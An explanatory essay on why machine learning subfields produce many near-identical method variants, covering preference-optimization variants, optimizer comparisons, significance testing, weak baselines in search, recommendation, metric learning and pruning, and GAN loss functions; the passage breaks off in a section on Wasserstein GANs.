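# Why machine learning subfields produce dozens of near-identical methods, and whether this slows progress

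## What a method variant is and how variants are compared

After someone publishes a machine learning method that works, other researchers often publish dozens of versions of it over the next few years, each with its own name and a small change. A method variant is a published method that changes one or a few components of an existing method but keeps its purpose and overall structure. Families of variants exist for the rules that train neural networks, the layers inside those networks, the objectives of image generators, and the techniques that turn raw language models into assistants. It is often unclear how much the members of a family differ, and whether the work that goes into them slows the field down.

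Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, trains a language model on pairs of responses in which one has been judged better than the other. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained one small language model with DPO and with 19 published variants of it, five times each, and tested the resulting models on school mathematics problems. None of the variants did significantly better than DPO, and one did significantly worse. How much this result rules out depends on the significance test and on how Li set up the comparison.

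### A small training run

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a model might predict $w \times x$, where $w$ is its only parameter. If its one training example has input 2 and correct output 6, the right value of $w$ is 3. Training starts from a guess, say $w = 1$, which gives a prediction of 2. The loss function is the quantity that training reduces. If the loss is the squared error, $(2w - 6)^2$, it starts at 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss as $w$ changes, $4(2w - 6)$. It starts at −16, and because it is negative, raising $w$ lowers the loss.

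The optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to change the parameters. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, subtracts the gradient times a number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, $w$ moves from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. With a learning rate of 0.3, $w$ overshoots to 5.8 and the loss rises to 31.36. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training rather than one learned during it.

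Momentum is a variant of gradient descent that adds a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous step to each new one. On the second step, plain gradient descent takes $w$ from 1.8 to 2.28. Momentum with $\gamma = 0.5$ adds half of the earlier move and reaches 2.68, which is closer to 3. Gradient descent is the baseline, the established method that the new one is compared against, and momentum seems to be better. But changing one hyperparameter, the learning rate, reverses the ranking. At a learning rate of 0.125, gradient descent lands exactly on 3 in one step and stays there, while momentum continues to 4.

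Real networks have millions or billions of parameters. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so the same method gives somewhat different results with different seeds.

Most variants edit only one line of this loop. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) trains language models by comparing several attempts at the same problem. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says of GRPO's variants that "every one is a small diff on the loop you already understand". A diff is the set of lines that changed between two versions of a file.

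### Four ways to be near-identical

Two methods with different names can be algebraically equal. This has happened with activation functions, the curves that a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) named the function $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ Swish, and noted that with $\beta = 1$ it is the same as the earlier Sigmoid-weighted Linear Unit. *Three Decades of Activations* (Kunc and Kléma, 2024) catalogued 400 activation functions and named several, such as the rectified power unit and the bounded ReLU, that other researchers had presented as new although someone else had already published them.

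Other pairs become equal after a change of hyperparameter. A variant called Dr. GRPO scores each attempt at a problem by its reward minus the average reward of the whole group. A related method, RLOO, subtracts the average of the *other* attempts instead. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first earns a reward of 1. Dr. GRPO scores that attempt 0.75 and the rest −0.25; RLOO scores it 1 and the rest −1/3. Every RLOO score is 4/3 of its counterpart, and the derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general factor, $G/(G-1)$ for a group of $G$ attempts. The learning rate can absorb a constant factor like this, as *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) points out. (If the loss has a second term with its own weight, that weight needs adjusting too.)

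Methods with different formulas can also give indistinguishable results. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Replacing the baseline's SwiGLU component with GeGLU, which uses a different curve, changed the average score on twelve tests from 48.29 to 48.34 percent. The baseline's own score varies much more than that from one random seed to the next.

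Variants may also differ only at certain scales or on certain tasks. In the same experiments, HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that keep a network's internal numbers in range, beat the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, its training broke down with all three random seeds.

These cases support different conclusions. For Swish and RLOO, algebra shows that no difference exists, whatever the model or data. For GeGLU, one experiment detected no difference, but another experiment might detect one. For HybridNorm, there is a difference, but it depends on scale.

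### Unifying analyses and controlled comparisons

A unifying analysis shows mathematically that several named methods are special cases of one formula. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives a compact example for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. RLOO and the original GRPO (which, unlike Dr. GRPO, also divides by the spread of the rewards) both push the model in the same direction, towards its correct answers and away from its wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, RLOO multiplies this push by $p(1-p)$ and GRPO by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, leaving aside a constant. These factors are 0.25 and 0.5 on a problem that the model solves half the time, and 0.09 and 0.3 on one that it solves one time in ten.

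So GRPO's update is twice as large as the other method's on the first problem and more than three times as large on the second. Because this ratio varies from problem to problem, no single learning rate can make the two methods equivalent. They differ by one square root, and experiments are needed to determine whether it helps.

That calls for a controlled comparison, a study that runs many published variants with the same code, data, model and tuning rules. Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens (word pieces) in the same order, with the same optimizer and nearly the same computation per step. Only the component under study changed. They also used one set of training hyperparameters for every method, because they thought tuning each method separately would bring back the confusion they wanted to remove. They accept that this puts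 a method at a disadvantage if its inventors recommend other settings.

The disadvantage can be large. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best weight decay, a hyperparameter that pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for the standard optimizer, AdamW. Any shared value therefore puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Shared settings favour the baseline if they come from years of work with it, but they favour the new method if nobody has tuned them for the baseline. Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in a much-copied AdamW recipe and made training up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for many new optimizers over AdamW.

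The alternative is to tune each method separately. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) argued that searching the same range of values for every optimizer is not neutral, since two hyperparameters with the same name can need different values. They gave each optimizer its own range. They reasoned that some methods contain others, so with enough tuning the more general method can never do worse. For example, momentum with $\gamma = 0$ is gradient descent, and the popular optimizer Adam can imitate momentum if one of its constants grows very large. In their experiments, Adam never did worse than momentum. Earlier studies had found that it did, but they had left some of Adam's hyperparameters at default values.

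The weak point in comparing best results is deciding what counts as "enough tuning". *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) objects that such a comparison hides the effort it took to find those results, and *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) adds that the best result depends on the range and grid of values that the researchers searched. Even an equal tuning budget, meaning the same number of settings tried for each method, favours some methods over others. Sixteen trials cover 16 values of one hyperparameter, four values each of two, or two values each of four. A small budget thus favours methods with few hyperparameters, and a large one favours flexible methods. Shared settings are probably the more informative test for someone who wants to drop a new method into an existing setup, and separate tuning for someone who can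 run a long search.

### Noise and false winners

Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline with three random seeds and got average scores of 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, is 0.21 points. A reported gain that does not clearly exceed this spread, called the noise floor, could be due to chance. They put the limit at roughly 0.5 points but warned that three seeds give only a rough estimate. The true floor may well be higher, because seeds are not the only source of chance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that data sampling and hyperparameter choice also shift results markedly.

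A significance test assumes that two methods are equally good and computes the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. At that threshold, two equally good methods will still appear significantly different about one time in twenty. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Running the same code under the names "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five seeds each, produced a p-value of 0.031.

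A 5 percent chance of a false alarm is tolerable for a single test, but the chance of at least one grows with the number of tests. Suppose a study compares 19 variants with a baseline and none of them truly differs from it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 19 come out correctly is $0.95^{19}$, or about 38 percent, which leaves a 62 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If the tests are only for improvements, each false alarm is a variant wrongly judged better than the baseline. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05 / 19 \approx 0.0026$. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent even when the tests are not independent, and they rarely are when they all use the same baseline runs. Of the 19 modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested, six beat the baseline at the ordinary threshold and two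 at the corrected one.

The correction only covers tests that someone has counted. When 19 teams each publish one variant and one test, nobody divides by 19.

### Why "not significantly better" does not mean "equal"

A test can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm that learns to control a simulated running robot. With five seeds each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, a gap of nearly 40 percent, but the p-value was 0.1. They calculated that, given how much the scores varied, a test with five seeds had a 51 percent chance of missing a true difference of that size, and that ten seeds would cut the risk to 19 percent. When they ran ten seeds, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

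Detecting small gains takes many more runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives a rule of thumb for experiments that run both methods under each seed. For 80 percent power at the 0.05 threshold, the number of seeds should be about $8\,(s/\Delta)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two methods across seeds. If $s$ is 2 points and a gain of 1 point matters, the rule gives 32 seeds. At the corrected threshold for 19 tests, the fuller formula behind the rule gives about 59. The Bonferroni correction protects against false winners, but with it a study with three or five seeds will miss most small improvements and some large ones. In Li's comparison, one variant averaged 4.1 points more than DPO and still failed the corrected test.

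Showing that two methods are equal requires a different procedure. Krishnamachari advises deciding before the experiment how large a gap would still count as "the same", say 2 points either way, and then computing a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that would contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. If the whole interval lies within the margin, for instance from −1.1 to +1.4 points, the data support equality. An interval from −1 to +5 points also includes zero, so the test reports no significant difference, but a gain of 5 points is still possible.

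## Classification, search, recommendation and pruning, 2006 to 2020: the first controlled comparisons

Well before the current wave of deep learning, some researchers doubted that new methods were much better than old ones. In the early 2000s a central problem in machine learning was classification, which means learning from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, such as bank customers who will repay a loan and those who will default. Newer methods, such as neural networks and support vector machines, could draw much more intricate boundaries between categories than older ones, and their supporters generally reported higher accuracy.

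### Most of the gain comes early

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, checked how much the extra complexity of newer classifiers had reduced error on ten randomly selected data sets. For each, he collected the error rate of a default rule that puts every case in the largest category, the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, and the lowest error rate he could find in the literature. Linear discriminant analysis dates from 1936 and separates categories with straight boundaries. On the Pima data set, the three rates were 35.0, 22.1 and 19.8 percent. The best method improved on the default rule by 15.2 percentage points, and linear discriminant analysis achieved 12.9 of those points, or 85 percent. That was the lowest share of the ten, and on seven data sets the share exceeded 90 percent.

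The remaining gain can still be important. On another data set, the old method captured 91 percent of the possible improvement but made nearly six times as many errors as the best one (8.3 percent against 1.4). Hand answered that small advantages often disappear in practice because the world changes after training. He trained linear discriminant analysis and a more flexible method, a decision tree, on a British bank's loan customers and applied both to later customers. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would have had to wait about that long to learn who had repaid before it could train the tree.

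This is only one example, and Stine wrote in a *Comment* that he had expected more cases of complex models failing. Friedman (2006), also in a *Comment*, agreed that researchers often oversell new methods but pointed out that an oversold method can still be important progress. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that there had been substantial advances and questioned only their size in real applications. He also conceded that the ratio of error rates might be the sensible measure for a stable problem such as reading zip codes. Hand's ten comparisons used other people's published results, with no common tuning rules. This probably makes the newer methods look better than they are, because the lowest of many published error rates is partly due to luck.

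### Why ten improvements may not add up

Search engine research had a longer record of published scores to examine. Its standard task, ad hoc retrieval, is to rank the documents in a fixed collection by their relevance to a new query. An evaluation programme called TREC supplies the collections, queries and human judgments of relevance. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) tabulated the scores in 108 papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. The scores had no upward trend, although many of the papers claimed significant improvements and researchers believed that a decade of small improvements had produced better systems. On one collection, the freely available search system Terrier had a mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant documents move up the ranking) of 0.248. Only four results published since Terrier's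 release in 2005 were higher.

A field can report steady gains while making little overall progress. Suppose an old system scores 0.200, and ten papers each change it in a different way and reach 0.210, a gain of 5 percent. If all ten changes fix the same weakness, a system that combines them still scores 0.210. If each change fixes a separate weakness and the gains multiply, the combined system scores $0.200 \times 1.05^{10} \approx 0.326$, a gain of 63 percent. The ten papers would report the same results in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the second team has to start from the first team's improved system, the third team from the second's, and so on. If another system already scores 0.248, none of the ten papers has advanced the state of the art, even if its gain over the old system is statistically significant.

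Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, tested whether a gain over a weak search system predicts a gain over a strong one. They applied six techniques for making search results more varied to the results of 71 systems. A significant gain on a weak system was a poor predictor of a similar gain on a strong one, and sometimes a technique made a strong system worse. So the total in the calculation above could even be below 5 percent.

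Kharazmi and colleagues were less convinced that search had stopped improving. The charts by Armstrong and colleagues combined experiments that gave systems only the title of each query with experiments that also gave them a longer description. The record scores typically came from systems given the longer text. When Kharazmi and colleagues kept only the title experiments, published results beat the TREC record more than once on every collection they re-examined, and on two collections most published results did. Armstrong and colleagues had also found that scores kept rising in one task, a form of web search called topic distillation. The evidence that researchers often used weak baselines is therefore stronger than the evidence that ad hoc search made no progress. A trend is also hard to measure when 108 papers use 83 different test collections.

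Weak baselines remained common. Lin (2018) complained that search researchers still chose convenient baselines. He noted that in language processing, each paper copies the previous results table and adds a row, which produces a running leaderboard. This makes it harder to ignore the latest best method, but it also preserves any mistakes in the earlier rows.

### How weak baselines spread

Such mistakes spread through metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a program can, for example, find other photographs of the same car model. The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images:

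$$L = [d_p - m_{pos}]_+ + [m_{neg} - d_n]_+$$

Here $d_p$ is the distance between two images of the same category, $d_n$ is the distance between two images of different categories, and $[\;]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Training therefore pulls images of the same category together until they are closer than $m_{pos}$ and pushes images of different categories apart until they are further than $m_{neg}$. The triplet loss instead requires an image to be closer to one of the same category than to one of a different category by some margin. Many later losses modify one of these two. The papers introducing them often reported accuracy more than double that of the contrastive loss and nearly 50 percent higher than that of the triplet loss.

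Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the low baseline numbers to a 2016 paper. Its code used only $N/2$ pairs from each batch of $N$ images, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later researchers cited the resulting numbers instead of running the old losses themselves. Other gains came from better networks. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 finds a matching car for 43.5 percent of images and GoogleNet for 33.9 percent.

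Musgrave and colleagues then trained the same network with 13 losses, plus one combined with a method for selecting useful pairs. Each got 50 rounds of hyperparameter search and ten final runs. The results, plotted by year of publication from 2006 to 2019, formed a nearly flat line. The contrastive loss had the highest accuracy on a data set of birds, 68.1 percent. On cars, CosFace, a loss from 2018, beat it by 85.5 percent to 81.8, and on products sold online, ArcFace, from 2019, beat it by 76.2 percent to 73.1. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend less than half a point either way, so these gains of three to four points are probably real, though far smaller than the published ones. CosFace and ArcFace came from face recognition, and earlier metric learning papers had left such losses out of their comparisons. The study used one network and mostly small batches. With a batch size of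 256, a loss called FastAP, which had done badly on birds, caught up with the others.

In recommendation, the task of choosing which films or products to show a user, researchers mostly failed to tune the older methods. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for this task at four major conferences, and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. They ran each of the seven methods with its original settings and data, and compared it with simple baselines that they had tuned with 35 trials each.

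One of these baselines recommends items similar to those a user already has. It measures the similarity of two items as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{r}_j \rVert + h}$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ lists which users chose item $i$, with a 1 for each user who did and a 0 for everyone else. Without the hyperparameter $h$, two items that the same single user chose have a similarity of 1, and so do two items that the same 100 users chose. With $h = 10$ the values become 0.09 and 0.91, so the method puts less trust in a coincidence. The inventors of one of the seven neural methods, Collaborative Memory Networks, had compared it with a version of this baseline that lacked $h$.

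Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. On one data set, recommending the same popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54 percent of the time, against 42 percent for Collaborative Memory Networks. Another neural method, SpectralCF, found 50 percent more relevant items than the best baseline when Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used the test data that its inventors had shared. But those data contained far more popular items than a random sample would. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues drew new random samples, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending popular items to everybody and much worse than the nearest-neighbour methods.

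The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple baselines by 10 to 20 percent. It also beat a tuned linear model from 2011 by up to 5 percent on some measures, but not on the measure for which both had been tuned. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), could reproduce 12 of 26 papers. Nearest-neighbour and similar simple methods beat eight of the 12. When the comparison also included established linear models, only one neural method clearly beat the older methods, and only on one data set.

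These studies cannot show how good the papers that nobody could reproduce were. They also favored the older methods, because each neural method was compared with several baselines, any of which could win by chance. Still, several newer papers used NeuMF, one of the neural methods that lost, as their state-of-the-art baseline. A new neural method could therefore beat NeuMF and still be worse than a linear model it was never compared with.

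### Eighty-one papers without a ranking

Pruning removes parameters from a network to make it smaller or faster. Most methods repeat the same loop: train the network, score each parameter, delete those with the lowest scores, and retrain to recover accuracy. The variants differ in how they score parameters, what share they delete in each round, how they retrain, and whether they compare scores within each layer or across the whole network. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues collected 81 papers for *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) to find out which methods worked best, and concluded that it was impossible to tell from the literature.

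The pruning papers used 49 data sets and 132 network designs, in 195 combinations. The most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one. Dozens of methods never appeared in any later comparison. Some methods were rediscoveries. For example, an influential 2015 paper reintroduced deleting the smallest parameters, an idea a physicist had published in 1989.

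Blalock and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks with a few simple rules to see how much such choices matter. On one network, comparing scores across all layers gave higher accuracy for a given size, while comparing them within each layer gave higher accuracy for a given theoretical speed. In one setting, changing the random seed moved accuracy from 61 to 88 percent. The experiments did not reproduce the published methods, so they cannot rank the 81 papers or show that the methods are equally good. A controlled comparison in metric learning found small differences between methods, but pruning had too few comparisons for anyone to know whether the same was true there.

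The literature did show that pruning can shrink a network a great deal with little loss of accuracy, and that many methods beat deleting parameters at random when the pruning is heavy. But it also showed that switching to a better network design generally helped more than pruning an existing one.

### Where later progress came from

Some of these fields did make progress later, and in search a new network design, the Transformer, was again part of the reason. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues report that Lin, despite his complaints about weak baselines, recognised that Transformers had improved some kinds of document retrieval. Search researchers had adopted them from language processing. Search had also produced smaller advances of its own. Kharazmi and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which Huston and Croft improved on the best ranking methods by modelling how the words of a query depend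 on one another. Huston and Croft had tuned the competing methods and tested them on several collections.

Small changes can also add up when combined in one system. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues describe how a collection of minor adjustments raised the accuracy of ResNet50 on a large image data set by four percentage points, enough to overtake newer designs. Their review of 107 critical surveys found inadequate baselines in many other subfields, including image generation, where a 2017 study had compared the losses of generative adversarial networks. Follow-up studies on standard classification benchmarks found little or no overfitting to the particular examples in popular test sets, a common worry because researchers had reused those sets for years.

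Recommendation research has become more open, but its choice of baselines has changed less. The field's main conference opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020, which grew from two papers that year to 22 in 2025. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed these papers and found that documentation and code sharing had improved, but that researchers still relied on the same few data sets and evaluation methods. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examined newer systems that try to infer what a user currently wants. It found that their inventors had again compared them with poorly tuned baselines, in some cases after restricting the baselines' size, and warned that real progress "may in fact be quite limited".

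The same problem affects recommenders based on diffusion, a technique that generates an output by gradually removing noise. The survey *Diffusion Models in Recommendation Systems* (2025) cites experiments in which the results of several such models varied widely between runs and some models did worse than simpler baselines. *Eval4DiRec* (2026) offers a shared framework for comparing diffusion recommenders.

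## GAN loss functions, 2014 to 2025

In image generation, researchers ran controlled comparisons while new variants were still appearing every week. The task is to learn from a collection of images, such as photographs of faces, and produce new images that could have belonged to it. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator better at spotting fakes and making the generator's fakes more convincing.

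### Two losses for the generator

Let $D(x)$ be the discriminator's output for a real image and $D(\hat{x})$ its output for a generated one. The discriminator minimises

$$-\log D(x) - \log(1 - D(\hat{x}))$$

averaged over many images. In the minimax version of the game, the generator has the opposite goal and minimises $\log(1 - D(\hat{x}))$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against a perfect discriminator, this is the same as minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence between generated and real images. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero only if they are identical.

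The minimax loss gives the generator a weak gradient early in training, when its images are poor and most need to improve. The discriminator might give one of these images a 1 percent probability, $D(\hat{x})$, of being real. This probability is the sigmoid of a raw score, and the slope of the minimax loss with respect to that score is $-D(\hat{x})$, or −0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended that the generator minimise $-\log D(\hat{x})$, now known as the non-saturating loss. Its slope is $-(1 - D(\hat{x}))$, or −0.99, so the same image produces a gradient 99 times as large.

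The original GAN code and the main later implementations used the non-saturating loss. But *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca et al., 2017) pointed out that many criticisms of the "standard GAN" apply only to the minimax version. Some later methods were therefore solving a problem that the baseline in use did not have.

### What the successors changed

GAN training could still become unstable, or the generator could produce only a few kinds of image, a failure known as mode collapse. The main new losses were meant to help with such problems. In the table, $\nabla D$ is the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the image, $AE$ is an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it), and $\lambda$ and $k_t$ are weights.

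| Loss | Discriminator minimises | Generator minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | $-\log D(x) - \log(1 - D(\hat{x}))$ | $\log(1 - D(\hat{x}))$ |
| Non-saturating | same as minimax | $-\log D(\hat{x})$ |
| Least-squares (LSGAN) | $(D(x) - 1)^2 + D(\hat{x})^2$ | $(D(\hat{x}) - 1)^2$ |
| Wasserstein (WGAN) | $-D(x) + D(\hat{x})$ | $-D(\hat{x})$ |
| WGAN-GP | WGAN loss $+\ \lambda(\lVert \nabla D \rVert - 1)^2$ between real and generated images | $-D(\hat{x})$ |
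| DRAGAN | minimax loss $+\ \lambda(\lVert \nabla D \rVert - 1)^2$ near real images | $\log(1 - D(\hat{x}))$ |
| BEGAN | $\lvert x - AE(x) \rvert - k_t \lvert \hat{x} - AE(\hat{x}) \rvert$ | $\lvert \hat{x} - AE(\hat{x}) \rvert$ |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1 - D(x)) + \max(0, 1 + D(\hat{x}))$ | $-D(\hat{x})$ |

Each new loss had a theoretical justification. The least-squares loss corresponds to a different measure of distance between distributions, the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence. It also flattens out more slowly than the original loss.

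The Wasserstein GAN addresses a weakness of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has its maximum value whenever two distributions do not overlap, however close they are. Suppose every real image is the number 0 and every generated image is the number 5. If the generator moves its images to 4, the divergence stays at $\log 2$, but the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the generated images must travel to match the real ones, falls from 5 to 4. A discriminator can estimate this distance if its output is an unrestricted number and never changes faster than the image does (a 1-Lipschitz function). "Wasserstein GAN" tried to enforce this limit on the rate of change by clipping the discriminator's parameters to a small range.

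WGAN-GP replaces WGAN's weight clipping with a gradient penalty, which pushes the norm of the discriminator's gradient towards 1. DRAGAN applies a similar penalty around the real images. The game-theoretic argument for this is that a discriminator that is nearly linear there brings the game closer to the convex case, for which standard guarantees exist. BEGAN uses an autoencoder as the discriminator and trains it to reconstruct real images well and generated ones badly. It justifies this with a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of reconstruction errors. The hinge loss follows the maximum-margin idea behind support vector machines and ignores real images that score above 1 and generated ones that score below −1.

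These losses were a small part of what researchers published, and many GAN variants changed the network or the application without changing the loss. *The gan zoo*, a public list of named GANs, had 73 entries when QbitAI's *GAN Zoo*, an undated Chinese article, reproduced it. *Adversarial Training in Affective Computing and Sentiment Analysis* (2018) estimated that there were more than 350 variants by September 2018. The Least Squares GAN and the Loss-Sensitive GAN both went by LS-GAN. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) put the number of GAN-related papers in 2018 at about 11,800, or 32 a day.

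### Seven losses with equal tuning budgets

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared every loss in the table except the hinge loss on four data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). Every loss except BEGAN, which needs an autoencoder, used the same network design. For each loss and data set, Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random hyperparameter settings, then retrained the best one with 50 seeds.

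Their main score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower for better images. FID compares the mean and spread of the numbers that an existing image classifier produces for real and generated images. With only one such number per image, FID would be $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for each set of images. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1 would score 0.64, so FID penalises a lack of variety. It does not penalise copying, so a program that stored the training images would do extremely well.

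These are the mean scores over the 50 seeds, leaving out failed runs:

| Loss | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least-squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

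Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the non-saturating one, and researchers have compared this finding to the situation of preference losses in 2026. The results for WGAN-GP fit that conclusion well, since it had the best score on faces and the worst on digits. The results for the plain Wasserstein loss fit less well, because it tied with the non-saturating loss on digits and did better on the other three data sets, by almost 14 points on faces. Lucky seeds are unlikely to explain a gap that large. But all 50 runs used the best setting from a single random search, and a second search might have found a better one for either loss. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the differences between losses depend on the data and the tuning than that there are no differences.

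To study the effect of the tuning budget, Lucic and colleagues repeatedly drew a random subset of the 100 results for each loss and recorded the best score in it. With small budgets, the losses reached similar scores and no statistically significant comparison was possible. A bad-looking loss with a larger budget could also beat a good-looking one. Suppose lower scores are better, and loss A scores 40 with every setting, while loss B scores 30 with one setting in ten and 60 with the rest. With one trial each, A has the better score 90 percent of the time. With 20 trials each, B has the better best score 88 percent of the time, because it needs only one good setting. Lucic and colleagues therefore asked researchers to report the distribution of best scores at a given budget instead of a single best score.

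Lucic and colleagues also tested the losses on drawings of triangles, where a program can measure how close each output is to a real triangle and how many of the possible triangles the generator can produce. The non-saturating and Wasserstein losses did well on both measures, and BEGAN did poorly. All of their experiments used modest networks and low-resolution images, and they warned that larger ones might reveal larger differences between the losses.

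### Penalties and normalisation

Fedus and colleagues added the gradient penalty from WGAN-GP to the non-saturating GAN, which does not use the Wasserstein distance. Training became more stable and less sensitive to hyperparameters. The results were similar to those of WGAN-GP with less computation, because the discriminator needed one update per generator update instead of five. The DRAGAN penalty helped too. There is no obvious reason for the WGAN-GP penalty to help here if it works by improving the estimate of the Wasserstein distance. The non-saturating GAN also learned a task that Fedus and colleagues built, in which the real and generated data start on separate parallel lines, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient.

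Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, then separated the loss from the other parts of a GAN by varying the penalties and normalisation, the loss, and the network design in turn. They used larger images, including 3 million pictures of bedrooms. They took some hyperparameter settings from published papers and found others by automated search.

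Spectral normalisation gave the most reliable gains. It divides the weights of each layer in the discriminator by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, so that small changes in an image don't cause huge changes in the output. In one comparison, the non-saturating loss with a gradient penalty needed at least six hyperparameter settings to bring FID below 100, while spectral normalisation reached a better score with two. Batch normalisation, a common technique in other networks, made results worse when the researchers added it to the discriminator. They recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation as the default, and found that the hinge loss performed about as well on CIFAR-10. They also found that research groups computed FID in different ways, which could shift a score by more than 10 percent, so a small gain over another paper's published score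 was weak evidence of a better method.

Varying one part at a time can hide combinations that work unusually well or badly. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) tested the Wasserstein and hinge losses with three gradient penalties each on CIFAR-10. Penalizing the largest single component of the gradient produced both the worst FID of the six combinations, 74.3 with the Wasserstein loss, and the best, 21.3 with the hinge loss. With the usual WGAN-GP penalty, the Wasserstein loss scored 30.2 and the hinge loss 26.1. The choice of loss can therefore matter a great deal for a given penalty, even if no loss is best overall.

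### The case against the Wasserstein explanation

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested whether WGAN-GP approximates the Wasserstein distance, as its theory requires. They calculated the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 photographs, which was 41.21. They then trained a WGAN-GP discriminator on the two sets for 300,000 steps, whereas in normal training it typically gets ten or fewer between generator updates. Its estimate, corrected for the discriminator's steepness, was roughly a tenth of the exact value.

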